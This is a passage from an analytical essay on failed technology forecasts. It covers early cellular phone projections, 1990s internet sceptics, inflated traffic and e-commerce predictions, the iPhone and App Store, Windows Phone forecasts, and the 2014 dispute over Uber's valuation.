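Motorola, AT&T's main rival, made its own projection of 207,399 phones in ten large markets for 2000. Time's *Shocker* found it in a trade magazine from November 1980 and compared it with the 109 million subscribers in the whole country. That comparison doesn't work because the projection covered only ten markets. The projection was almost certainly far too low, but the size of the error is unknown, partly because it isn't clear whether Motorola meant subscribers, total sales or sales in the year 2000. If it meant subscribers, and the ten markets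 had a fifth of the national total, the projection was too low by a factor of about 105. If it meant one year's sales, there is no suitable figure to compare it with.

### Later forecasts and the waiting lists

Forecasters kept guessing too low after the service opened. The table combines forecasts from American Heritage, one by the telephone company GTE reported in Tech Monitor, and one by the consultancy EMCI reported in RCR Wireless' *60 Million Plus People Will Subscribe to Cellular by 2000, EMCI Predicts*.

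| Date of forecast | Forecaster | US subscribers forecast | Actual | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | AT&T (attributed) | 0.9 million by 2000 | 109 million | 121 |
| 1984 | Fortune magazine | 1 million by end of 1989 | 3.5 million | 3.5 |
| 1990 | Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette | 56–67 million by 2000 | 109 million | 1.6–1.9 |
| Early 1990s | GTE | 40 million by 2000 | 109 million | 2.7 |
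| 1994 | Herschel Shosteck Associates | 60–90 million by 2004 | 182 million | 2.0–3.0 |
| 1995 | EMCI | 80 million by 2000 | 109 million | 1.4 |

The forecast in the first row missed by far more than the others, even allowing for its longer horizon. Going from 120,000 phones to 900,000 in twenty years takes growth of 10.6 per cent a year. NASA's figure for the growth of mobile telephones in the 1970s was 7 per cent. So the forecast looks like a projection of the old service growing a little faster than before, though this is a guess, since nobody seems to have published the method.

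If that is how the forecasters did it, they did not measure demand, because the old service had grown only as fast as the FCC released channels, and its subscriber count left out people on the waiting list. Better evidence came in April 1981, when two FCC commissioners wrote that AT&T's trial in Chicago had shown demand to be "substantially greater than previously anticipated". *Comments on Cellular Radio* (1981) includes their statement.

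The number of subscribers passed 900,000 in about 1987, some thirteen years earlier than forecast. By 1991 it was 7.6 million, according to the GAO, Congress's auditor. That was already about eight times the forecast. These phones were analogue and did little except make calls. Each area had only two operators, and most of the buyers were businesses. Digital networks, flat-rate plans and text messages therefore can't explain why the forecast failed, although some of them help to explain why it failed by so much.

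### What changed by 2000

The next table sorts the main changes. The prices come from Sheth and Sisodia, and the figures on channels and spectrum come from *A Brief History of Mobile Communications*.

| Change | What happened | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Handset price | About $4,000 for a handheld phone in the mid-1980s, under $100 for the cheapest ten years later | Price fall |
| Monthly bill | Average of $197 in 1985, about $70 in the mid-1990s | Price fall, though lighter users also lowered the average |
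| Size and battery life | From a 40-pound car unit to a pocket phone that could stay on all day | Product improvement |
| Digital transmission | Three calls in the spectrum that had carried one | Product improvement that lowered costs |
| Spectrum and licences | 120 MHz more in the 1990s, on top of the original 40 | Mainly a price fall |
| Competition | From two operators in each area to as many as eight | Price fall |
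| Prepaid plans | Customers could pay in advance, without a contract | Price fall, in the form of a cheaper way to start |
| Roaming | Phones gradually came to work in other companies' areas | Product improvement that needed a complement |
| Text messages | Phones could exchange short written messages | New use with a network effect |

The amount of spectrum the government allocated affected the cost per user, because a transmitter site could cost a million dollars and an operator with more channels could spread that over more customers. Davis reports AT&T's estimate that cutting each system's allocation from 64 MHz to 20 MHz would raise the cost per user from about $650 to $1,600, not counting the phone.

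Competition did less at first than its advocates had hoped. In 1993 the GAO found that the two operators charged nearly the same prices in at least two thirds of the areas. In 1995, however, revenue grew more slowly than subscriber numbers, which Dataquest (1996) attributed to lower charges of every kind, including roaming charges.

Roaming is the strongest candidate for a missing complement. The technical standard allowed any phone to work on any system, but companies also had to agree on how to bill each other's customers and stop fraud. Nationwide service arrived only in the late 1990s. In 1998 AT&T, by then back in the mobile business, offered a flat price with no extra charge for roaming or long distance. Its subscriber numbers rose by more than half, and its network became congested. The Los Angeles Times' *An evolution from talk to text* dates the surge in American adoption to this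 plan. The billing agreements made the plan easier to offer, but customers mainly saw a simpler and lower price.

Network effects probably mattered less for mobile phones than for the first telephones. A mobile phone could reach every ordinary telephone from the day somebody bought it, so early subscribers did not have to wait for others to join. But people later went from ringing a car and hoping someone was in it to ringing a person, wherever that person was. This made it more useful to carry a phone and more awkward to be without one, which is a network effect, though nobody seems to have measured it.

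### A missed price fall or a missed complement

The number of buyers can be written as N = D(p, q, c), where p is the price, q is the quality of the phone and its service, and c is the available complements. A forecaster who misses a fall in price may understand what people want but still calculate N using the wrong p. Missing a complement makes c wrong, so the forecast would be too low even if the price never changed.

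The two errors can be hard to separate. Suppose a product would have 1 million buyers at a high price and 50 million at a low one, and a complement would raise these numbers to 3 million and 100 million. If the price falls and the complement arrives, the product gains 99 million buyers. If we count the price fall first, it accounts for 49 million of them and the complement for 50 million. If we count the complement first, it accounts for 2 million and the price fall for 97 million. Both splits are correct, and they differ because each change adds more buyers when the other has already happened.

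This matters less for mobile phones before 2000, because they had no large outside complement. American Heritage says that voice remained the essential service on most mobiles even after designers had turned to data. *A Brief History of Mobile Communications* describes early e-mail and internet services as often falling short of expectations. Mobile apps came later still. If carriers had offered only voice calls in 2000, they would probably have kept most of the 109 million subscribers.

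It is harder to determine how much of the miss was due to price and how much to quality. NASA reports that a household survey for General Electric offered a mobile phone for $750 plus $50 a month. Only 1.5 per cent of respondents said they would definitely or very likely buy one, another 4.4 per cent said "possibly", and 76 per cent said definitely not. Fifty dollars in 1982 was equivalent to about $77 in 1994, slightly more than the average bill in the mid-1990s. Yet by 1994 there were about 11 million personal subscribers, or roughly one for every nine households.

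Far more people were therefore paying a similar monthly charge. The phone had become hundreds of dollars cheaper, which must account for part of the difference, but it was also small enough to carry and worked in many more places. The comparison is rough, since people often misjudge what they will buy and the survey's $50 may not have included calls. A 1991 AT&T study supports it, however, estimating that more than half of American households would be interested in some form of pocket phone service once it had been widely available for ten years. An AT&T manager attributed this to the appeal of a phone people could carry with them.

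Better and cheaper phones thus explain most of the error, and missing complements explain little of it. The 900,000 forecast is therefore a poor example of the pattern that electric motors illustrate, though people often tell the two stories together. American Heritage goes further, saying that the mobile phone did not inspire any inventions in other fields until the 1990s. Phone makers waited for chips and batteries from elsewhere and then adopted them. The mobile phone of the 1980s was not a general-purpose technology by Bresnahan's third condition, which requires a technology to prompt inventions in the industries that use it.

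Forecasters missed the fall in prices, though it was easier to foresee than a use no one had imagined. In answers to a congressional chairman in April 1981, the FCC's staff wrote that only businesses and affluent individuals would be able to afford cellular phones at first, but that equipment prices would probably fall until more and more people could.

### What Craig McCaw did with the same figures

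When McCaw read AT&T's projections in 1981, his family's cable company had revenue of about $5 million a year. He applied for cellular licences, which then cost about $4.50 per resident of the area. By 1983 he had licences in six of the thirty largest markets. He then used AT&T's data to project future income, and persuaded bankers to accept the licences as collateral for loans to buy more.

McCaw's first licence purchases did not require much foresight, although they are usually described as a triumph of it. If 900,000 Americans subscribed, about one person in 255 would be a customer, so a price of $4.50 per resident came to roughly $1,150 per subscriber. At the average 1985 bill, a subscriber would bring in that much in six months. McCaw would still have had to build a network and wait for customers, but the licences looked fairly cheap even if AT&T's forecast was right.

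McCaw's purchase of LIN Broadcasting in 1989 was a much bolder bet. He paid $3.5 billion for control of the company, or $350 for each person in its service areas, which included New York and Los Angeles. About one American in seventy had a mobile phone that year, so if LIN's areas matched the national average, he paid nearly $25,000 per existing subscriber. That price made sense only if mobile phones became a mass product. He had nine more years of evidence than AT&T had in 1980, and he was not alone in his opinion, since he had to outbid the telephone company BellSouth.

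One buyer's success is limited evidence that others could have forecast better, because so many people bet on cellular that some were bound to do well. When the FCC began awarding licences by lottery, it received more than 90,000 applications for the smaller markets, many from people who hoped to win a licence and sell it. RCR Wireless mentions a beauty salon owner and a group of dentists among the winners whom McCaw's staff flew around the country to buy out. McCaw's success is stronger evidence than most because he had to show his reasoning to bankers, who could check it.

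AT&T bought a third of McCaw's company in 1992 for $3.8 billion and the rest in 1994, in a deal valued at $11.5 billion or $12.6 billion, depending on the source. McCaw had planned to join his licences into one national network so that customers could make and receive calls wherever they went, a plan that did not depend on anyone finding a new use for the phone.

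## Forecasts of the web in the 1990s

The web owed far more of its value to outsiders than the early mobile phone did. Tim Berners-Lee, a computer scientist at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, began building it in 1990 as a set of linked pages that people could read over the internet. The internet was already about twenty years old. Over the next decade, other people added graphical browsers, search engines, secure payment, advertising and fast home connections. Three writers became famous for doubting the internet during those years, and they made quite different mistakes.

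### Clifford Stoll, February 1995

Stoll was an astrophysicist who had been online for two decades. His article appeared in Newsweek on 27 February 1995 under the headline "The Internet? Bah!", according to The 1995 Blog (2015). The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* reprints the article and also credits Stoll with two predictions that are not in it: that hardware would "top out" in the mid-1990s and that the internet would die after 1996.

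Stoll gave no dates or figures, but he predicted that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, no CD-ROM would replace a competent teacher, and no network would change how government works. He also mocked the ideas that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet and that shops would become obsolete.

Some of this was badly wrong. Amazon opened that July and sold $148 million worth of books in 1997, according to the US Commerce Department report *The Emerging Digital Economy* (Margherio, Henry et al., 1998). But Stoll was right about shops for at least a decade. Online sales made up 2.0 per cent of American retail sales in 2004, according to the Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2004*.

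Stoll's article lists complements that the internet lacked. He spent 15 minutes looking for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar and found a biography by a schoolchild, a broken computer game and a picture of a London monument. Several times he could not connect because sites were overloaded. He also noted that the internet had no editors or reviewers, no trustworthy way to send money, and no salespeople.

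Stoll did not treat all of these gaps as permanent. He described his own experience of search and overloading but made no forecast about either. His argument about payment didn't depend on the gap lasting, because he wrote "even if there were a trustworthy way". His book of the same year, *Silicon Snake Oil*, is clearer. In a passage that Elon University reproduces, Bill Cheswick, a programmer at AT&T, told Stoll that the payment problems were technical details that people were already fixing. Stoll disagreed, because software "can never give the same sense of trust" as dealing face to face. In another of the university's extracts, he expected enthusiasts to adopt digital cash, if it ever came, while everyone else kept using cheques and notes.

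So Stoll knew about the most important missing complement for shopping, and someone in the field had told him it was coming, but he misjudged how much it would add. His error looks most like Rosenberg's pattern, in which people value a new technology by how well it replaces an old one, because he compared the network with newspapers, shops and teachers throughout. He had some grounds for doubt, since videotex, an earlier system for news and shopping on a screen, had failed in the United States. Search may be a different case. *Re-reading Clifford Stoll's 1995 Internet predictions* (WJC, 2018) points out that Stoll's book said little about the web, just as browsers and search engines were improving quickly.

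### Robert Metcalfe, December 1995

Metcalfe, who developed the Ethernet system for connecting computers, wrote in the trade magazine InfoWorld that the internet would "soon go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse". Elon University keeps a record of the sentence and much of his reasoning.

His main argument was about capacity. The internet handled overloads badly, and traffic had choked it during the O. J. Simpson verdict. Customers paid a flat rate, so heavier use brought in no extra money for new lines. His other reasons concerned complements. Digital money cost 50 cents or more per transaction, and according to Elon University's extract, he expected "little Internet commerce" without cheap small payments. He thought advertising might be an exception, "but probably not". Elon University also records that he expected local telephone companies to lose interest in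 faster home connections.

The internet did not collapse, and in 1997 Metcalfe put a copy of his column predicting the collapse in a blender and ate it in front of an audience. By then he had defined a collapse as more than 50,000 people losing access for more than an hour. England (1996), in *Metcalfes "imminent death of the internet" prediction*, quotes a colleague's objection that, by this definition, the internet would "die" whenever IBM's web servers failed to answer 100,000 people.

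The strain was real, however. In *Summary on Internet Traffic Growth Myths* (2010), Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who had measured internet traffic at AT&T Labs, reports that several network engineers told him they remembered growth slowing sharply in 1997 because of a shortage of capacity. Equipment makers did not yet have the technology to carry the traffic, and local telephone companies were slow to supply lines. Metcalfe had found a real bottleneck but overestimated the damage. His forecast was mostly an engineering error, like the one about the gas turbine, though he also had some doubts about complements.

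### Paul Krugman, June 1998

Krugman, an economist then at MIT, predicted that the internet's growth would "slow drastically", and that it would be clear by 2005 or so that its effect on the economy had been no greater than the fax machine's. The forecast appeared in the technology magazine *Red Herring*, in a list of short predictions beside his article *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* (Krugman, 1998).

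Krugman based the first prediction on an objection to Metcalfe's law, which holds that a network's value rises with the square of the number of users. The square comes from counting every possible pair of users, but Krugman thought that most people had nothing to say to each other. This is a fair criticism of the law, because if each of n users wants to reach only k others, there are at most kn useful connections, and the total grows in proportion to n instead of n². But it is a poor reason to expect growth to slow, because a new user still gains k useful connections. The objection also leaves out everything people do online besides talking to each other. The number of users rose from about 100 million at the end of 1997 to about a billion in 2005, as some of the experts in Margherio and colleagues' report had expected.

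The economic prediction is harder to judge because Krugman named no measure and the fax machine's effect is unclear. He also predicted that productivity would drop sharply in 1998, but it kept growing quickly, and he later admitted that his scepticism about a productivity boom had been wrong, according to Econlib (2014). Computers and cheaper chips drove much of that boom, so the boom doesn't show how much the internet contributed. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet, the Fax Machine* treats the growth forecast as a complete failure and the economic one as partly defensible. Online shopping was still small in 2005, though sales figures miss free services such as search and e-mail.

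Krugman started from the same puzzle as David did in his work on electric motors. He wrote that computers had become much more powerful without becoming comparably more useful, and gave word processors as an example. David expected this gap to narrow as firms reorganised their work, while Krugman expected it to persist.

### How the missing pieces arrived

The table gives early versions of five complements and the sceptics who discussed each one in the passages above.

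| Complement | Early versions | Discussed by |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical browsers | Mosaic, 1993; Netscape Navigator, 1994 | None of the three |
| Search | WebCrawler, 1994; AltaVista, 1995; Google, 1998 | Stoll |
| Secure payment | Encrypted card sales, 1994; Netscape's SSL, 1995 | Stoll, Metcalfe |
| Advertising | Banner advertisements, 1994; advertisements beside Google's results, 2000 | Metcalfe |
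| Broadband | Cable and telephone-line services, late 1990s | Metcalfe |

Encrypted payment already existed when Stoll's article appeared in February 1995. In August 1994, a customer of NetMarket, a small company in New Hampshire, bought a Sting CD over the internet with an encrypted card number. Netscape, which made the leading browser, published its encryption system, SSL, the same month as Stoll's article. With SSL, a shop's computer sends the browser a certificate, signed by a trusted company, that helps identify the shop. The two computers then agree on a secret key and use it to scramble the card number.

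Berners-Lee's 1989 proposal for the web treated data security as secondary because exchanging information mattered more to physicists at CERN than keeping it secret. The US government restricted commercial traffic on the main American network, which it funded until 1995. Elon University describes the end of that network as "making way for commercial and consumer use".

Shoppers did not need the personal trust that Stoll thought essential. American law already limited a cardholder's loss from fraud to $50, so shoppers could take a chance on an unfamiliar shop. AP reported that ten million people in the United States and Canada had bought something on the web by the end of 1997, up from 7.4 million six months earlier. In 2008 the payments consultant Dave Birch, while making fun of Stoll, still wrote that there was no completely trustworthy way to send money online, although PayPal was "doing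 a pretty good job". Metcalfe's cheap small payments never became common on the web. A 50-cent fee would take half the price of a one-dollar article but only 2.5 per cent of the price of a $20 book, so shops managed without small payments, and advertising paid for most articles.

Search, by contrast, was missing because nobody had a complete list of pages. Berners-Lee let anyone publish a page without registering it, which helped the web to spread but left no central record. For a while he kept a list of sites by hand. In 1994 Brian Pinkerton, a student at the University of Washington, released WebCrawler, which followed links from page to page and indexed every word it found. Researchers at the Digital Equipment Corporation launched the much larger AltaVista in December 1995, ten months after Stoll's article.

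These search engines could find hundreds of pages that mentioned Trafalgar, but they were not good at putting the useful ones first. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, two Stanford students who founded Google in 1998, ranked pages by the links that pointed to them. In a common version of their formula, the score of a page p is

R(p) = (1 − d)/N + d · Σ R(q)/L(q),

where N is the number of pages, the sum covers every page q that links to p, L(q) is the number of links on q, and d is usually 0.85. A link counts for more if it comes from a page with a high score and few other links. The method used links that millions of people had made for their own readers, so it worked better as the web grew. In early 1995 there were far fewer links to count, and even a brilliant engineer might have struggled to give Stoll his date.

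Broadband took longest to arrive, and Metcalfe was right about it for several years. In 1998 the most common home modem still took 46 minutes to download a three-and-a-half-minute video. Margherio and colleagues calculated that a fast connection over the same telephone wires would take ten seconds.

### Traffic that doubled every hundred days

Other forecasters in the same decade were far too optimistic. In its 1998 report, the Commerce Department stated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days (about 12.5-fold growth each year). It took this claim from UUNET, one of the largest companies carrying that traffic.

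In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko tested the common claim that traffic doubled every three months. The main American network carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Doubling every three months would have multiplied this by almost 17 million in six years. Even with a generous estimate of 500 million users, each would have had to transfer about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most had modems that ran at 28,000 bits per second at most, and used them for less than an hour a day.

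Odlyzko estimated that traffic had doubled about once a year, except in 1995 and 1996, when it did grow at the faster rate. Most carriers kept their figures secret, so he relied partly on networks that published theirs. Traffic from the United States to the Swiss academic network grew by 88 per cent a year between 1996 and 2001. When the network tripled the capacity of that badly congested link in 1998, traffic rose only briefly above its growth trend, which suggests that congestion had not been holding back a vast amount of traffic.

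The difference mattered to companies laying cable because traffic that doubles annually grows eightfold in three years, while traffic that doubles every 100 days grows nearly 2,000-fold. In 2000 the head of Level 3, which sold fibre capacity, told financial analysts that the supply of American fibre could not possibly meet demand within the next few years. Carriers laid so much fibre that a large amount went unused, and many of them went bankrupt. Online video became an enormous source of traffic only after those bankruptcies.

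Many experienced engineers knew by the late 1990s that the claim was false. They told Odlyzko that they had kept quiet partly out of loyalty to colleagues and partly because the story helped them win bigger budgets. At the end of 2000 he met managers at AT&T's internet business, who had been telling customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold each year. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold, so they believed they were losing market share when it was in fact doubling. Bresnahan's explanation, that someone else often has the missing knowledge, fits this case well, except that here the knowledge would have lowered the forecasts.

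### A trade forecast from the peak of the boom

In early 2000 the research company Forrester predicted that American businesses would sell each other $2.7 trillion of goods and services online in 2004. It expected 53 per cent of this to pass through online marketplaces such as auctions and exchanges (*eMarketplaces Will Lead US Business eCommerce To $2.7 Trillion In 2004*).

The Census Bureau put the 2004 total at $1.82 trillion, which makes the forecast 48 per cent too high. But the official figure includes electronic data interchange, a system older than the web that companies' computers used to exchange orders, often over private networks. It accounted for 85 per cent of online sales by wholesalers, excluding manufacturers' own sales branches. If the same share applied to all business trade, only about $270 billion came from newer methods, and the forecast was ten times too high. That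 probably overstates the error, because some electronic data interchange had moved onto the internet by then, so the right figure lies somewhere between the two.

Marketplaces almost certainly fell far short of the $1.4 trillion that Forrester's percentage implies. The Census Bureau's total excludes them, but marketplaces and traditional agents and brokers together made up only about a tenth of wholesale trade in 2002. Forrester's evidence that companies were interested included a survey in which 71 per cent of executives planned to connect to marketplaces by 2001, but the respondents were attending Forrester's own conference on online trade.

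The consultancy Gartner made a bolder forecast, that worldwide online trade between businesses would rise from $145 billion in 1999 to $7.29 trillion in 2004, according to Datamation's *New reports* (2000). That required growth of about 119 per cent a year. American manufacturers' online sales, by the official measure, grew by 7.5 per cent a year from 2000 to 2004. Both companies expected complements and even named them, but like the enthusiast in the worked example, they assumed that every complement would arrive on time.

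### Whether the sceptics were typical

Stoll and Metcalfe both thought they were in the minority. Stoll later recalled that he was trying to speak "against the tide of futuristic commentary", and Metcalfe complained that almost all the predictions for 1996 assumed the internet's continued exponential growth. Sceptics have an interest in describing themselves this way, so an independent record would help to check their accounts.

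The best collection of these forecasts is Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*, which contains more than 4,200 statements that about 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995. Janna Anderson, a professor at Elon, compiled it in 2003 with 65 students. Many of the statements are enthusiastic. In 1995, Berners-Lee looked forward to his daughter finding a roll-up colour screen in a cereal packet, a remark New Statesman (2016) highlighted when recommending the database. Others worried because they expected the network to succeed. One critic feared that media conglomerates would control the single wire into each home and make access very expensive.

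This suggests that the famous sceptics were unusual, but the database can't show how unusual. The researchers did not mark predictions as right or wrong, and they have published no count of optimists and pessimists. They also began with 200 "Internet personalities", who were probably more optimistic about the Internet than the general public, and Elon University acknowledges that Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte are slightly over-represented. A proper count would have to sample people instead of statements, because a single column by Metcalfe supplies at least six entries.

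## The smartphone before and after app stores

The web gained its complements gradually over a decade, but outside software reached the iPhone all at once. Apple began selling the phone on 29 June 2007, and for a year users could install other companies' programs only by bypassing its restrictions. The App Store opened in July 2008, so we can compare the same platform with and without most of its complements.

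### A year without outside programs

Apple (2007) announced the iPhone as a combined mobile phone, iPod music player, and device for e-mail, maps and the web. It had planned to lock the phone's system for security, according to *iPhone to run third party web apps*. In June 2007 it partly relented and invited outside developers to write web applications. These could make a call or show a place on a map, but AppleInsider's *iPhone to support third-party Web 2.0 applications* noted that they had to run inside the phone's browser. A native app, by contrast, is stored on the phone and can directly use hardware such as the camera and motion sensor.

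Apple changed course in October 2007 and promised developers the tools to write native apps. Apple itself had at first put a low value on third-party apps, or at least cared more about security and control. Anyone forecasting the iPhone's future in the spring of 2007 therefore had to predict Apple's policy as well as the technology.

### What happened after July 2008

The store opened with just over 500 native apps, according to AppleInsider's *iPhone App Store downloads top 10 million in first weekend*, and had more than 800 within days. Over 90 per cent of the apps cost less than $10, and developers kept 70 per cent of the price. The table combines Apple's announcements with Gartner's sales counts, some of which come from AppleInsider's *Apple surpasses Sony, Motorola in total handset sales*.

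| Year | iPhones sold | Apps in the store, mid-year | Total paid to developers by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 3.7 million | None | None |
| 2008 | 13.7 million | 800 | Just opened |
| 2009 | 24.9 million | 65,000 | Not announced |
| 2010 | 46.6 million | 225,000 | $1 billion |
| 2011 | 89.3 million | 425,000 | $2.5 billion |

Apple sold 0.7 million iPhones in the three months before the App Store opened and 6.9 million in the three months after. That tenfold jump should not be attributed to apps, because the old model had nearly sold out by June and a new one, the iPhone 3G, went on sale the day after the store opened. The new phone had a faster connection and GPS, and American buyers paid $199 with a contract, compared with a starting price of $499 for the first model. It was also on sale in 21 countries, according to MacRumors' *Apple Sells 1 Million iPhones, 10 Million Apps Downloaded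 in First Weekend* (2008). The iPhone 3G sold a million units in three days, while the first model took 74 days to sell that many.

Later growth had other causes too. MacTech (2011) reported that Gartner attributed most of the 87 per cent rise in 2010 to expansion into new countries and the end of deals that had tied the iPhone to one phone company in each market. Competition between phone companies then made the iPhone cheaper to own. Sales grew at much the same rate each year from 2009 to 2011, while growth in the number of apps slowed sharply. This is only weak evidence against apps as a cause of the growth, since the first thousand good apps probably mattered more than the next hundred thousand.

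Phones people already owned provide better evidence of the apps' value. A free update brought the store to the 2007 iPhone, giving its owners hundreds of new uses without changing the hardware. Owners of iPhones and of the iPod touch, a similar device without the phone, downloaded 10 million apps in the store's first weekend. This shows people wanted apps, though many of the downloads were free and some were surely novelties.

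Developers' income is a poor measure of that value. By June 2010 Apple had sold more than 50 million iPhones for around $600 each, including what phone companies paid. Developers had received $1 billion, about 3 per cent of the amount spent on the phones. That $1 billion excluded advertising and anything people bought through apps but outside the store, such as taxi rides.

### Ballmer's 2 or 3 per cent

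The most famous forecast about the iPhone came from Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, who told USA Today in April 2007 that there was "no chance" of it winning significant market share (Lieberman, 2007). He said that 1.3 billion phones were sold each year, and that he would rather have Microsoft's software in 60 to 80 per cent of them than have the "2% or 3%" that Apple might get.

Ballmer's 2 or 3 per cent meant 26 to 39 million phones a year. Apple's target for 2008, its first full year of iPhone sales, was 10 million, or 0.8 per cent of the total phone sales Ballmer cited. Apple beat its target by more than a third but still sold only about half of Ballmer's lower figure. The forecast that people now quote as a classic underestimate was therefore about three times as high as Apple's target, though Ballmer gave no date for it.

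Ballmer's range held for several years. Apple's share of all phones was 2.1 per cent in 2009 and 2.9 per cent in 2010. According to Gartner (2015), it then rose to 8.3 per cent in 2013 and 10.2 per cent in 2014, three to five times what he expected.

Steve Ballmer dismissed the iPhone because he thought it cost too much and that business users would want a physical keyboard for e-mail, as TechRadar's *Microsoft CEO laughs at iPhone* reported. These reasons had little to do with apps. In 2016 he said he had missed Apple's idea of building the price into the monthly phone bill, according to MacRumors (2016). This explanation has some merit, because the iPhone 3G cost $300 less up front than the first model had at launch. But AT&T charged $10 a month more for data, which offset $240 of that saving over a two-year contract.

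Ballmer was also aware of complements. He called the phone a "general purpose device" in the same interview, and Microsoft's phone system, Windows Mobile, already ran other companies' programs. He was reasoning from personal computers, where Microsoft licensed its software to many manufacturers and Apple had a few per cent of the market. Phones followed a similar pattern, but Google benefited instead of Microsoft. Google's Android system ran on 80.7 per cent of the smartphones sold in the last quarter of 2015, and Windows on 1.1 per cent, according to Gartner (2016).

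*In your face Steve Ballmer* (Park, 2007) reported that the iPhone also overtook Windows Mobile in the United States in the third quarter of 2007. The iPhone had no third-party native apps at the time, so better design must account for much of that early lead.

Some forecasters were optimistic in 2007. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2017) recommended Apple's shares ahead of growth in 2009, because the phone would also attract people who wanted an iPod. The recommendation was good, and the analyst's reasoning did not depend on an app store either.

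### Windows Phone, second by 2015

Four years later, forecasters made the opposite mistake. In February 2011 Nokia, the largest phone maker, announced that it would replace its own system, Symbian, with Microsoft's new Windows Phone. Within two months, Gartner and the research company IDC predicted that Windows would be the second most common smartphone system in 2015, ahead of the iPhone. MSPoweruser's *IDC Expects Windows Phone To Be No.2 Smartphone OS By 2015* gives IDC's figures, and *Android smartphone share to rise, prices to fall* (2011) gives Gartner's.

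| System | IDC's forecast for 2015 | Gartner's forecast for 2015 | Actual share in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 45.4% | 48.8% | 81.5% |
| iPhone | 15.3% | 17.2% | 15.9% |
| Windows | 20.9% | 19.5% | 1.9% |
| BlackBerry | 13.7% | Not reported | 0.3% |

The last column comes from the quarterly counts in Gartner (2015) and its later releases. Both companies' iPhone forecasts were very close. Gartner underestimated total smartphone sales, forecasting 1.1 billion when people bought 1.42 billion. It also greatly overestimated sales of Windows phones, forecasting about 215 million when people bought 27 million.

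Gartner had raised its forecast for Windows "solely by virtue of Microsoft's alliance with Nokia", according to its press release, reprinted in Engadget's *Gartner* (2011). In eWeek's *Windows Phone 7 Will Crush Apple iOS by 2015* (2011), IDC's analyst, Ramon Llamas, also cited the alliance, which combined Nokia's hardware with what he called a differentiated platform. IDC expected Symbian to have 20.9 per cent of the market in 2011 and Windows to have the same share in 2015. The match may be a coincidence, but Gartner and IDC both seem to have assumed that Nokia could move most of its remaining customers to Windows.

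Nokia had told customers that its current phones had no future, but it would not have a full range of Windows phones until 2012, so they had little reason to wait. Redmondmag's *Smartphone Market To Grow* (2011) reported a warning from the journalist Larry Dignan that Nokia was "essentially taking a year off" and that the customers it lost might not come back. Meanwhile, other manufacturers could use Android for free.

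The apps didn't arrive in time either. Instagram reached Windows Phone only in late 2013, Snapchat never released an official version, and Google blocked the YouTube app that Microsoft had written itself. Developers and buyers were each waiting for the other, like the makers and users in the investment example. Microsoft tried to solve this by paying some developers. In 2014 it also bought Nokia's phone business, which made it a competitor of the manufacturers it needed. In December 2015, IDC blamed the weak sales largely on a lack of support from manufacturers, according to TelecomTV's *Worldwide Smartphone Market Will See the First Single-Digit Growth Year on Record*.

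IDC and Gartner had counted a complement at nearly its full value as soon as two companies announced it. The research company Ovum was more cautious, expecting Windows to reach only third place, and not until 2016, according to Fox Business' *IDC*. Ovum still overestimated Windows' share, but BlackBerry collapsed so completely that Windows was third by 2015 with under 2 per cent.

### The dispute over Uber

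Uber, a service for ordering a car with a driver, is one of the complements that nobody named in 2007. It needs smartphones for both passenger and driver, satellite positioning, digital maps and a stored payment card. All of these were common by June 2014, when investors invested in Uber at a valuation of $17 billion. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, thought the valuation was far too high.

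Damodaran (2014) estimated that the world spent $100 billion a year on taxis and limousines and expected this to grow by 6 per cent a year. Uber would win 10 per cent of the market within ten years, keep 20 per cent of each fare as revenue, and turn 40 per cent of that revenue into operating profit. The profit in the tenth year would be

$179 billion × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.40 = $1.4 billion.

He then converted the cash Uber would generate into today's money, at a discount rate that fell over time from 12 to 8 per cent, and took off a tenth for the chance that the company would fail. This gave $5.9 billion. He calculated that a value of $17 billion would require the market to be three times as large or Uber's share to be more than twice as large.

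Bill Gurley, an early Uber investor and board member, replied to Damodaran in July 2014 on the blog Above the Crowd. He compared Damodaran's use of the existing taxi market to the forecast of 900,000 mobile phones. He argued that a service that was cheaper, quicker and easier to pay for would create new trips, such as taking children to practice or going out to dinner three miles away. More passengers would attract more drivers, which would shorten waits and attract still more passengers.

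Gurley's best evidence came from San Francisco, where people had spent about $120 million a year on taxis and limousines before Uber. The company's chief executive said Uber alone now took in a "healthy multiple" of that. Gurley guessed that car hire worldwide would grow to three to six times its old size. He also expected services like Uber to replace 2.5 to 12.5 per cent of the $6 trillion he thought people spent each year on owning cars. Together, these estimates put the market at $450 billion to $1.3 trillion. He argued that Uber could plausibly reach $250 billion in fares, 25 times the $10 billion implied by Damodaran's estimates of market size and share.

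In *Possible, Plausible and Probable* (2014), Damodaran granted that Gurley knew Uber far better than he did and that Gurley's story was more likely than his own. But he wrote that insiders find it hard to doubt their own companies and that many plausible markets never materialise. He also doubted that Uber's network effect would extend from one city to another, because a large fleet in New York doesn't shorten waits in Miami. When he put a version of Gurley's assumptions into his own model, with a $300 billion market and a 40 per cent share, he valued Uber at $53.4 billion.

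In the table, we redo the arithmetic with Uber's accounts for 2024, the tenth year, and its results for July to September 2026, multiplied by four to give an annual rate. The 2026 results come from secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). Bookings are what customers pay, including the drivers' share.

| | Damodaran's forecast for year ten | Uber in 2024 | Uber in late 2026, yearly rate |
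|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings | $17.9 billion | $163 billion | $239 billion |
| Revenue | $3.6 billion | $44 billion | $59 billion |
| Operating profit | $1.4 billion | $2.8 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Profit per $100 of bookings | $8.00 | $1.72 | $2.34 |

Damodaran's forecast was too low by a factor of nine for bookings but only by a factor of two for profit. If he had known the true bookings and kept his other assumptions, he would have predicted a 2024 profit of $13 billion, nearly five times the actual figure. He had underestimated both how much people would use the service and how much Uber would have to spend on drivers, discounts and insurance, and these two large errors mostly cancelled out. Uber's operating losses from 2016 to 2022 came to roughly $30 billion.

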